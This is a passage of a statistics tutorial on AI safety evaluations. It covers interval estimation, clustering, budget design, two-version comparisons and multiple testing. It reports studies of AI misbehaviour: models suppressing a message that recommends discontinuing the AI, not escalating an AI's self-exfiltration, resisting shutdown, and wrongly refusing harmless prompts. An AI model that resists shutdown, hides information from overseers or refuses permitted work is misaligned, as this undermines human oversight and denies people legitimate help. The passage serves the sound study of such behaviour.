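Next, the evaluator multiplies these probabilities over the 20 scenarios. For version A the product is $P(0)^{18} \times P(2) \times P(4)$. It is largest at about $a = 0.05$ and $b = 1.86$, which give a population rate of 2.7% and a $\rho$ of 0.34. Under this distribution, most scenarios have rates very close to zero and a few have rates far above it.

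The last step is to add priors and compute the posterior. The model has only two parameters, so a computer can evaluate the product on a fine grid of values for $\mu$ and $\rho$, multiply it by the prior, and sum over $\rho$. With uniform priors on both, the 95% credible interval for version A's population rate is 0.9% to 15%. Replacing the prior on $\mu$ with the Jeffreys prior gives 0.6% to 13%.

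| Method | 95% interval for version A |
|---|---|
| Wilson, 200 independent runs | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Clustered standard error, symmetric | −1.3% to 7.3% |
| Wilson, 61 effective runs | 0.8% to 10.8% |
| Beta-binomial, Jeffreys prior on the mean | 0.6% to 13% |
| Beta-binomial, uniform prior on the mean | 0.9% to 15% |

The change matters for decisions because it raises the probability that version A's rate exceeds 5%. When we treated the runs as independent, that probability was 12% with a uniform prior and 9% with a Jeffreys prior. In the hierarchical model, it is about 45% and 32%, respectively. The upper limits are high because, with only 20 scenarios, we can't rule out that a few more in every hundred provoke misbehaviour most of the time. The choice of prior also matters more, since the data now amount to 20 scenarios rather than 200 runs.

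The fitted model also estimates a rate for each scenario by adding $a$ and $b$ to that scenario's counts. The scenario with 4 cases in 10 gets an estimate of 34% instead of 40%, the one with 2 cases gets 17%, and each clean scenario gets 0.4% instead of zero. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It protects against overreacting to the worst scenario in a small sample, but it relies on the assumption that the scenarios are draws from one distribution. If an evaluator deliberately wrote two of the 20 to be extreme, pooling them with the rest would understate the danger in those two.

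### How well a correction from earlier data works

The formulas above are old, but evaluators have had little evidence of how well they predict the spread of real test results. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked them on problems that share a source, which raise the same difficulty as runs that share a scenario. The main data set was GSM-Symbolic, a school mathematics test with many variants of each question, generated from a template. A small mathematics model answered the problems, and Qiu drew repeated samples of 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from.

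| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The intervals in the last column treat the problems as independent. They stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row while the true spread more than tripled, so with 10 templates they contained the true score only about half the time. The model tended to get all the variants of a template right or all of them wrong, and $\rho$ was about 0.74.

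Qiu then asked whether a pilot, a small set of earlier results, could predict this loss of precision. Across 20 ways of splitting the data, pilots on 15 other questions predicted that the standard deviation with 10 templates would be a median of 3.49 times that with 100, and the median measured ratio was 3.52. The errors of individual pilots' predictions ranged from −13% to +16%.

The textbook design effect alone predicted only 2.77. It assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the samples from 100 templates used a large share of those available, which reduced the spread between samples. The better prediction came from multiplying the between-template variance by $1 - t/T$, where $t$ is the number of templates drawn and $T$ the number available. This finite-pool correction is relevant to any evaluator who draws a large share of a small collection of scenarios, unless the collection itself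 represents a wider population.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories, the pilot used the public results of 10 earlier systems. The pilot predicted the typical loss of precision to within 3% when the tasks came from at least two repositories. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the predicted increase in the standard deviation was 24%, and the measured increase was 16%.

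Qiu also used the pilots to widen the intervals, multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. For the average success rate on one attempt, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples in both tests. For the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts, coverage reached only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Qiu suggests that the pilot was too small to estimate $\rho$ for this second measure, or that the formula omits something that matters more for it, but couldn't tell which. The safety equivalent would be the share of scenarios in which a model misbehaves at least once in 16 runs, so evaluators who report that figure shouldn't rely on this correction.

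Estimating the clustering from the test itself works badly when there are few sources. Resampling whole templates gave 85% coverage with 10 templates. On SWE-bench, resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one, since a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

The company could therefore use version A's results as a pilot for version B. Applying A's design effect to B's single case raises the upper limit of B's Wilson interval from 2.8% to 6.9%. However, B's results may cluster differently. Qiu's $\rho$ for SWE-bench ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most of the submitted systems, and the study did not test transfer between models on GSM-Symbolic.

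A correction can also work well when the evaluator hasn't found the cause of the clustering. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qiu treated each combination of subject and difficulty as a source, and the correction raised coverage from 58% to 95%. But the problems had no shared sources. The scores varied because the mix of subjects and difficulties changed from sample to sample, and fixing the mix gave 99% coverage without any correction. An evaluator who can fix the share of easy and hard scenarios in advance should do so before applying a correction.

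### Mixed models and larger hierarchies

The beta-binomial model handles one version of a model and one level of grouping. When many models face the same scenarios, a mixed model can use all the results at once. A simple one has the form

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \tau^2)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the rate of model $j$ in scenario $i$. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, so the equation never produces a rate below 0% or above 100%. The term $\alpha_j$ is the model's general tendency, and $u_i$ is how strongly the scenario provokes the behaviour in every model. The model is "mixed" because it estimates each $\alpha_j$ as a fixed number but treats the $u_i$ as random draws from a population with variance $\tau^2$. Further terms can represent experimental factors, such as a threat in the prompt.

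Keller and colleagues, whose guidance NIST published as AI 800-3 in February 2026, applied statistical models of this family to the results of 22 language models on three question sets. They estimated each language model's underlying ability, the difficulty of each question, and how much of the variance was between questions and how much was within them. According to NIST, the estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from simple averages, and the intervals were narrower. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the estimated difficulties bore little relation to the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers.

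The narrower intervals depend on stronger assumptions. The equation above assumes that a scenario which raises the odds of misbehaviour for one model raises them by the same factor for all, and that the scenario effects follow a bell curve. Simple averages need neither assumption. NIST notes that fitting a mixed model also provides ways to check its assumptions, and 22 models provide plenty of data for this. The company has only three versions and seven cases in total, so it couldn't check the assumptions or gain much from sharing information between versions.

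*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, takes a Bayesian approach and allows more levels. Repeated runs belong to questions, questions to subdomains, and subdomains to domains. The statistical model draws the values at each level from a distribution defined at the level above, and the package estimates a rate and a credible interval at every level. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. An average over all the answers would be about 78%, because there were more reasoning items. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains. An evaluator could get that midpoint by averaging the two domain scores, but with only two domains, the width of any interval around it depends heavily on the prior for how much domains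 differ.

In another example, closer to version A, Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test for agents, about ten times per task. On most tasks a model either passed every time or failed every time. A binomial model with a single success rate can't produce that pattern, so they used a beta-binomial model in which each task has its own rate.

Luettgau and colleagues claim that their methods work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where they consider the kind of standard errors Miller recommends to be unreliable. The criticism is fair, because clustered standard errors are reliable only when there are many scenarios. But a hierarchical model is stable in small samples because of its priors and its assumption that groups resemble each other, so the evaluator has to defend both. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before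 the analysis to check whether the priors imply plausible results. The software estimates the posterior by random sampling, so the evaluator also has to check that several independent sampling chains agree.

A single Beta distribution may not describe the scenarios well. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses a mixture of up to four Beta distributions and chooses the number with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. One distribution was enough in 95% of the paper's fits to repeated tasks, which gives some support for using the plain beta-binomial model. The method is meant to predict results over many more attempts than the evaluator has made. With five attempts per task, it estimated the results of 60 attempts on sets of 30 competition problems with an average error of about 5 points, compared with 13 when each task's observed rate was used directly.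 Once there were as many real attempts as the target required, direct estimates were more accurate.

For version A, the fitted distribution implies that about 10% of scenarios would produce at least one case in 10 runs, which matches the data, and that about 20% would in 100 runs. The 20% figure is an extrapolation that depends on how many scenarios have rates of 1% or 2%, and 10 runs can barely distinguish those rates from zero.

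Tironi and colleagues assume that attempts at a task are independent given the task's rate, and that tasks are independent draws from one population. Their intervals for 30 tasks with five attempts each were 25 to 30 points wide, so a small budget still gives an imprecise answer. All 60 intervals contained the result from 80 attempts, but this is weaker support than it seems because those attempts were on the same 30 tasks. The intervals also allow for the choice of tasks, which made them wider than this check required.

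### How to divide a budget between scenarios and runs

If new scenarios are free and only runs cost money, each run should use a new scenario. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for prompts and responses. When the total number of runs is fixed, more runs per scenario means fewer scenarios, which increases the between-scenario part of the variance.

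Scenarios for testing agents are rarely free, because someone has to write and check them. Suppose a new scenario costs $c_s$, a run costs $c_r$, and the total budget is $C$. With $m$ runs per scenario, the budget pays for $C/(c_s + m c_r)$ scenarios, and the variance of the estimated population rate is

$$\frac{(V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}/m)(c_s + m c_r)}{C}$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $m$. One, $V_{\text{between}}\,c_r\,m$, grows with $m$, and the other, $V_{\text{within}}\,c_s/m$, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of runs per scenario:

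$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_r}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With version A's $\rho$ of 0.25, the second fraction is 3. If a scenario costs as much as 20 runs, the best number of runs per scenario is about 8. If it costs the same as one run, for example because software generates it, the best number is about 2. The company's choice of ten runs per scenario is best if a scenario costs as much as 33 runs. The table shows the standard errors for a budget equal to the cost of 600 runs, using the variances observed for version A.

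| Runs per scenario | A scenario costs as much as 20 runs | A scenario costs as much as 1 run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 scenarios, 3.3 points | 300 scenarios, 1.0 points |
| 2 | 27 scenarios, 2.6 points | 200 scenarios, 1.0 points |
| 8 | 21 scenarios, 2.2 points | 66 scenarios, 1.2 points |
| 10 | 20 scenarios, 2.2 points | 54 scenarios, 1.3 points |
| 50 | 8 scenarios, 3.1 points | 11 scenarios, 2.7 points |

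The evaluator needs $\rho$ before the test, but a rough value from a pilot or an earlier version is enough, because the standard error changes little near the optimum. With expensive scenarios, anything from 5 to 15 runs per scenario gives a standard error within 0.1 points of the best. Running at least some scenarios twice is wise even when the formula gives one run, because single runs can't show how much of the variance comes from chance within a scenario.

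The rule changes if the target is the rate on a fixed set of scenarios. Every scenario then needs at least one run, and the remaining budget goes to repeats. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*. They wanted to estimate the average over five planned runs of each of 880 coding tasks, with a budget of 1,100 runs. They ran every task once, then ran a random 220 of them a second time. If the repeated runs mostly agree, the unobserved runs probably would too, so the interval can be narrower. For 15 of 16 model configurations, their intervals were narrower on average than those from choosing 1,100 of the planned runs at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

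Another option for a fixed set is to concentrate repeats on the scenarios whose outcomes vary most. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes running every question a few times, then dividing the remaining runs in proportion to each question's observed standard deviation. This is risky for rare misbehaviour. After version A's first ten runs per scenario, the procedure would assign every remaining run to the two scenarios that had produced cases and none to the other 18. Yet a scenario with a true rate of 5% has a 60% chance of producing no cases in ten runs. Giving every scenario a minimum number of extra runs avoids this problem.

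Besides more scenarios and runs, a budget can buy tests on more scaffolds and benchmarks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted mixed models to nearly 30,000 runs from nine agent benchmarks, with separate terms for the model, the task, the scaffold and their combinations. They scored how reliably each benchmark ranked the underlying models, from 0 to 1. Because most benchmarks had used only two or three scaffolds, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised that score by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. These are projections from the fitted model, but the same reasoning applies as for scenarios. If the company wants a rate that holds across scaffolds, it needs runs on more than one.

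## Compare two models or two conditions

Suppose version B is version A after further safety training, and the company wants to know whether the training reduced misbehaviour. The observed rate fell from 3% (6 of 200 runs) to 0.5% (1 of 200). Both rates are uncertain, so the company needs an interval for the difference between them. We again treat the runs as independent for now.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the question

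A common shortcut is to check whether the two rates' intervals overlap. Version A's Wilson interval (1.4% to 6.4%) overlaps version B's (0.1% to 2.8%), but that doesn't show that the difference could easily be chance. If the intervals didn't overlap, that would be strong evidence of a difference.

When two estimates are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is

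$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

The standard error of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. If the two standard errors are equal, the 95% intervals for the rates overlap until the rates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once they are 2.77 standard errors apart. If version A had misbehaved in 8 runs instead of 6, its interval (2.0% to 7.7%) would still have overlapped with B's, but Fisher's exact test, explained below, would have given a p-value of 0.04.

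For the actual data, the normal approximation gives an interval of −0.1 to 5.1 percentage points for the fall. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that such intervals contain the true difference much less often than they should when samples are small. A better choice is Newcombe's interval from 1998, which combines the Wilson limits of the two rates. If $d$ is the observed difference and $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper Wilson limits, it runs from

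$$d - \sqrt{(\hat p_A - l_A)^2 + (u_B - \hat p_B)^2} \quad\text{to}\quad d + \sqrt{(u_A - \hat p_A)^2 + (\hat p_B - l_B)^2}$$

For versions A and B, the interval is −0.3 to 5.9 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a large fall.

### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value for this comparison without a normal approximation. It takes the total number of cases, seven, as given. If both versions had the same rate, every way of distributing seven cases over the 400 runs would be equally probable. The probability that exactly $k$ of them occur in version A's runs is then

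$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{200}{k}\binom{200}{7-k}}{\binom{400}{7}}$$

The probability is 5.3% for six cases and 0.7% for seven, so a split at least this unfavourable to A has a probability of 6.1%. An equally lopsided split against B is just as probable, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.12. The fall is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test is conservative with so few cases because only a few p-values are possible. A 7–0 split would give 0.015 and a 6–1 split gives 0.12, with nothing in between, so an evaluator who uses the 0.05 threshold is accepting a false-positive rate of only 1.5%.

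The experiment also had little power. If the true rates were 3% and 0.5%, Fisher's test with 200 runs per version would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 31% of the time. The company shouldn't read the p-value of 0.12 as evidence that the training did nothing.

### The probability that the rate fell

A Bayesian analysis can estimate the probability that version B's rate is lower than version A's. With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(7, 195) for A and Beta(2, 200) for B. A computer draws a rate from each posterior, checks which is lower, and repeats this thousands of times. B's rate is lower in about 97% of the draws. The same draws give a 95% credible interval of −0.2 to 5.6 percentage points for A's rate minus B's.

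A 97% probability sounds much stronger than a p-value of 0.12, although both come from the same seven cases. Part of the gap is because the p-value counts splits in both directions. The one-sided p-value is 6.1%, compared with a 3.4% posterior probability that B is worse. The rest comes from the prior. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Altham, who showed that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with a very conservative prior. For these data, that prior adds one imaginary clean run to version A and one imaginary case of misbehaviour to version B. The posterior probability that B is worse then exactly equals the one-sided p-value of 6.1%.

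The 97% is the probability that the rate fell at all. The probability that it at least halved is about 80%, and the probability that it fell at least sixfold, as the observed rates did, is about a third.

### Test both models on the same scenarios

Comparing two models on the same scenarios usually gives a more precise result, because a scenario that provokes one model often provokes the other. If the evaluator takes the difference within each scenario, the shared part cancels out. The variance of the difference between the averages is

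$$\text{Var}(\bar s_A - \bar s_B) = \text{Var}(\bar s_A) + \text{Var}(\bar s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\bar s_A, \bar s_B)$$

An unpaired analysis leaves out the last term. Miller calls the improvement from pairing "free" because it needs no extra runs. In his example, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing cuts the variance by a third. If one model did well where the other did badly, pairing would increase the variance.

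McNemar's test applies this idea to yes-or-no outcomes when each model has one outcome per scenario. Scenarios where both models behaved the same way can't show which is better, so the test ignores them. Let $b$ be the number of scenarios where only the first model misbehaved and $c$ the number where only the second did. If the models were equally likely to misbehave, each of these $b + c$ scenarios would be like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that $b + c$ fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as $b$ to $c$. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), for example, uses this test to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B.

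Suppose the company had written 200 scenarios and run both versions once in each, with the same totals of six cases and one. If B's single case occurred in a scenario where A also misbehaved, the split would be 5–0 and the p-value 0.06. If it occurred elsewhere, the split would be 6–1 and the p-value 0.125. Readers can't tell these results apart from the totals alone, which is a good reason to publish the outcome of every scenario.

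*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) gives an example of how overlapping confidence intervals can mislead. Gemini and Grok models classified the same 546 patient descriptions, and the intervals for their accuracy overlapped. Only one model was right on 23 of the descriptions, split 17 to 6, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.035. The difference was no longer significant after a correction for testing several pairs of models.

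The same method can compare two prompts or check whether a result is repeatable. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest of Claude Opus 5 on 18 flawed problems. The count of interest was 9 in the first run and 8 in the second, although the verdict changed on 7 of the 18 problems. The changes nearly cancelled out, so McNemar's test gave a p-value of 1.

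### How shared scenarios weaken the comparison

Versions A and B each ran ten times per scenario in the same 20 scenarios. McNemar's test doesn't fit these data because it needs paired runs, and there is no reason to pair A's third run in a scenario with B's third run. The company should instead calculate the difference between the two versions' rates in each scenario and treat those 20 differences as the data.

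The result depends on which scenario version B misbehaved in. If B's one case of misbehaviour was in the scenario where A misbehaved most, the standard error of the average difference is 1.8 points and the 95% interval is −1.2 to 6.2 points. If it was in a scenario where A never misbehaved, the standard error is 2.3 points and the interval is −2.3 to 7.3 points. Both intervals are much wider than the one for independent runs.

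A permutation test shows how little evidence there is about new scenarios. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes one that randomly reverses the sign of each difference. If the two versions were interchangeable in every scenario, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the share of sign patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Here only two or three of the 20 differences aren't zero, so there are four or eight patterns to consider. The two-sided p-value is 0.5 whichever scenario B's case occurred in.

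If the company only wants to compare the versions on these 20 scenarios, the evidence is stronger. An exact test that redistributes the cases between the versions within each scenario gives a p-value of about 0.1. What the company wants to estimate matters more here than the choice between Fisher's test and a Bayesian analysis.

A rough correction for clustering also lowers the posterior probability that B's rate is lower than A's. If the company treats each version's 200 runs as 61 independent ones, the effective number calculated earlier for version A, that probability drops from 97% to about 80% with uniform priors, or 85% with Jeffreys priors. This correction assumes that B's cases cluster as much as A's, and it leaves out the benefit of pairing.

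To plan a better experiment, the company can use Miller's formula for the number of scenarios needed to detect a difference $\delta$:

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\frac{V_{\text{diff}}}{\delta^2}$$

Here $V_{\text{diff}}$ is the variance of the differences between scenarios. For a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, the first factor is about 7.85. Detecting a fall of 2.5 points would take roughly 80 to 130 scenarios with ten runs per version in each, depending on which of the two variances above is closer to the true value. More runs per scenario can also make smaller differences detectable. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8.

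### The o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparison

A comparison published by OpenAI researchers in 2024 illustrates the problem of small data sets. They reported that reasoning models such as o1 refused harmful requests more reliably than other leading models and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones. To claim both improvements over a competitor, they needed evidence of a difference on each measure.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the results on two public data sets were enough to support the claim against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The data sets were the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, some of which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to stab a balloon. Beyer and colleagues estimated the scores by counting pixels in the published chart, then ran an unpaired test on each data set. The table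 adds 95% intervals from the normal approximation.

| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Difference in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, automated judge | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 8.6 (2.8 to 14.4) | 0.004 |
| Harmful requests refused, human check | 92% | 90% | 2 (−2.5 to 6.5) | 0.38 |
| Harmless prompts not refused | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 4 (−1.1 to 9.1) | 0.12 |

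The difference on harmless prompts was not significant, so these tests don't establish both improvements. The advantage on harmful requests also depended on the automated judge and mostly disappeared when people checked the responses. Beyer and colleagues still consider OpenAI's overall finding sound because the original paper also reported results on larger internal data sets. The public data sets were too small. An unpaired test would need about 820 harmless prompts per model to have 80% power to detect a 4-point difference at these rates.

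A paired test might have changed the verdict on the harmless prompts, since both models were given the same ones. Claude wrongly refused 28 of them and o1 refused 18. If all 18 were also among Claude's 28, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.002, and if none were, 0.18. The result would be significant if the two models shared at least 13 of those refusals, but outside researchers can't check this without the outcome for each prompt.

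### Differences, risk ratios and odds ratios

Evaluators can describe the same change in three ways. The difference subtracts one rate from the other, and the risk ratio divides one by the other. The odds ratio divides the odds, where the odds of a behaviour with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}$$

The three measures can rank changes very differently. The first row shows versions B and A, and most of the other rows are examples from Järviniemi and colleagues.

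| Lower and higher rate | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 3% | 2.5 points | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 1% and 5% | 4 points | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 50% and 54% | 4 points | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1% and 2% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 33% and 50% | 17 points | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 96% and 98% | 2 points | 1.02 | 2.0 |

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are rises of 4 percentage points. Odds ratios also treat a behaviour and its absence symmetrically. Version A's odds of misbehaving are 6.2 times B's, so B's odds of behaving well are 6.2 times A's. Risk ratios lack this symmetry, since A misbehaves six times as often as B but behaves well only 2.5% less often.

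The main objection is that expected harm depends on absolute rates, so a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know them. A rise of 4 percentage points means 40,000 more cases per million tasks whether the rate starts at 1% or 50%, and the added harm is the same if each case does equal damage. An odds ratio of 2 could mean about 10,000 more cases per million (from 1% to 2%), 170,000 (from 33% to 50%), or one (from one in a million to two in a million).

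Odds ratios are also easy to misread. Järviniemi and colleagues write in a figure caption that a 2:1 odds ratio loosely corresponds to doubling the rate. This is about right when the behaviour is rare, but doubling the odds of a behaviour that occurs half the time raises its rate only to 67%.

An odds ratio within scenarios can't be applied directly to the average rate across scenarios. Suppose a threat in the prompt multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 4 in every scenario. Half the scenarios start at 5% and rise to 17%, while the other half start at 80% and rise to 94%. The average rate rises from 42.5% to about 56%, which is an odds ratio of only 1.7.

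Odds ratios are useful for studying what influences a model, and differences for estimating consequences. Readers can calculate either if the evaluator reports both underlying rates. The intervals matter as much as the choice of measure. For versions A and B, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.7 to 284 using Fisher's test, and the credible interval with uniform priors runs from 0.9 to 32. Reporting only that the training cut misbehaviour sixfold would hide nearly all of that uncertainty.

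### Logistic regression and *Propensity Inference*

Comparing two versions is simple because only one thing changes. An experiment that varies many features at once needs a statistical model to separate their effects, and logistic regression is the standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes. *Propensity Inference*, the UK AI Security Institute study introduced earlier, is a large experiment of this kind. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how 12 features of a situation ("factors") affect "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions a model takes on its own that people would disapprove of.

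Studying relative effects is useful because a single rate can have several explanations. Suppose a model resists being shut down in a scenario designed to provoke resistance. It might have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario might be able to push it into almost any behaviour. Varying whether the model is under threat helps to separate these explanations. Similarly, a new model that rarely interferes with shutdown may care less about its own survival, or it may be less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up. Comparing situations where interference would and wouldn't change the outcome provides more direct evidence.

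Six of the factors were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a system that pursues goals and weighs the consequences of its actions. The other six were a comparison group. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the division is a judgement call.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| The AI has a stated goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour |
| Its goals conflict with those of humans | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
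| It faces replacement or another threat | Instructions on how to reason |
| People will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant content |
| The unsanctioned action would succeed | Date of the scenario |
| Its reasoning is private or visible | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

The 11 environments gave models different opportunities to misbehave. In one, an assistant chose which messages a chief executive would see and could suppress one recommending that the company discontinue the AI. In another, a security analyst could fail to escalate an incident in which an AI had copied itself out of the company's systems. GPT-5 judged whether the behaviour occurred, using a description specific to each environment.

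For each run, the researchers randomly chose a setting for every factor, independently of the others. With few exceptions, they varied all 12 factors in every environment. They then fitted the model

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + c_2(F_2) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

where $p$ is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour and $F_i$ is the setting of factor $i$. The number $c_i(F_i)$ is how much that setting adds to the log-odds. If a threat adds 0.7 more than no threat does, it multiplies the odds by $e^{0.7}$, or about 2, whatever the other settings are. When they combined data from several models and environments, each pair of a model and an environment had its own starting level $b$, but the factor effects were the same for all pairs.

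Järviniemi and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis, which helps when some conditions produce no cases of misbehaviour. Without a prior, comparing versions A and C would give an infinite odds ratio, because C never misbehaved. They gave each $c_i(F_i)$ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They call this prior uninformative, but it makes extreme effects unlikely before any data are seen, with a 95% probability that the odds ratio between any two settings of a factor is between 1/16 and 16.

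The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, and the judge found unsanctioned behaviour in 132,669 of them (21%). That overall rate means little, because the researchers took more samples where they expected to learn more and favoured settings likely to provoke the behaviour. The cases were also spread very unevenly. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, had none in nine of the 11 environments.

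The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions to avoid actions people wouldn't approve of, and instructions about acting independently. Of the statistically clear effects that a stated goal or goal conflict had in a single model and environment, 92% were increases in unsanctioned behaviour. Threats and claims about whether the AI's reasoning was private had less consistent effects. Whether the action would succeed made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences, though the cues about success were often subtle and the models may have missed them.

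To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each group improved the regression's predictions, both on its own and when added to the other. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the improvement, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. These figures exclude six of the 23 models, whose data were inconclusive. The share did not clearly rise or fall with model capability.

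More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of this trend came from one environment. In it, a user asked the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the judge counted not sending it as unsanctioned. When there was a conflict, recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification first, which could be a sensible response. When the researchers excluded this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models, and strategic factors explained less of those models' behaviour. The trend is therefore weak evidence that capable models are becoming more strategic.

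Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Because they tuned the environments to produce unsanctioned behaviour, even the relative effects may not carry over to ordinary use. Some models, especially the Claude 4.5 family, often said they suspected they were being tested. The study measured only behaviour, without explicitly modelling what the AI believed or wanted, so it can't show whether a model was scheming.

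The regression assumes that the factors don't interact, and a brief check of a few interactions found nothing significant. To see how well the regression could predict behaviour, the researchers ran some configurations 30 times each. Even with extra factors specific to each environment, it captured only about half of the predictable variation on average, and the 12 main factors alone often captured much less.

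The number of environments is a bigger constraint than the number of samples. The 11 environments are variations on six basic scenarios, and the combined analysis assumes that a factor has the same effect in all of them. Its intervals therefore don't fully reflect how the effects might differ in a seventh scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a hierarchical model that would let the effects vary between environments, but they expect that precise estimates would require many more environments than they could build.

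## Control error rates when testing many things or stopping early

The tests so far assume that the evaluator makes one comparison and fixes the number of runs in advance. But the company might score every run for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, check the results each evening and rewrite any scenario that produces no misbehaviour. Each of these can raise the false-positive rate well above the stated 5%.

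### How false positives accumulate

Suppose the company compares versions A and B on 20 behaviours, such as lying to a user or deleting a log, and the training changed none of them. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

and the expected number of false positives is $20 \times 0.05 = 1$. The problem is smaller for rare behaviours. At the 1.5% false-positive rate that Fisher's test had with seven cases, 20 tests would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time.

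The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. Holm's method is slightly less strict. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and rejects each null hypothesis until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The divisor can shrink because, if the first rejection was correct, at most 19 true null hypotheses remain. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the tests are related.

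The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. The evaluator sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $k \times 0.05/20$, and reports the findings with the $k$ smallest p-values. The table shows both methods on five invented p-values, and the other 15 are all above 0.05.

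| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

Without correction, the evaluator would report five findings. Holm's method leaves one and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the third, even though its p-value is above its own threshold, because the fourth meets its threshold.

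Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 studies to measure how much statistical power each correction loses. Each study tested 20 outcomes, three of which had real effects, each of which a single test would detect 81% of the time.

| Correction | Chance of any false positive | False discovery rate | Real effects found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 22% | 2.4 |
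| Holm | 4.5% | 2.3% | 1.3 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 10.9% | 4.2% | 1.5 |

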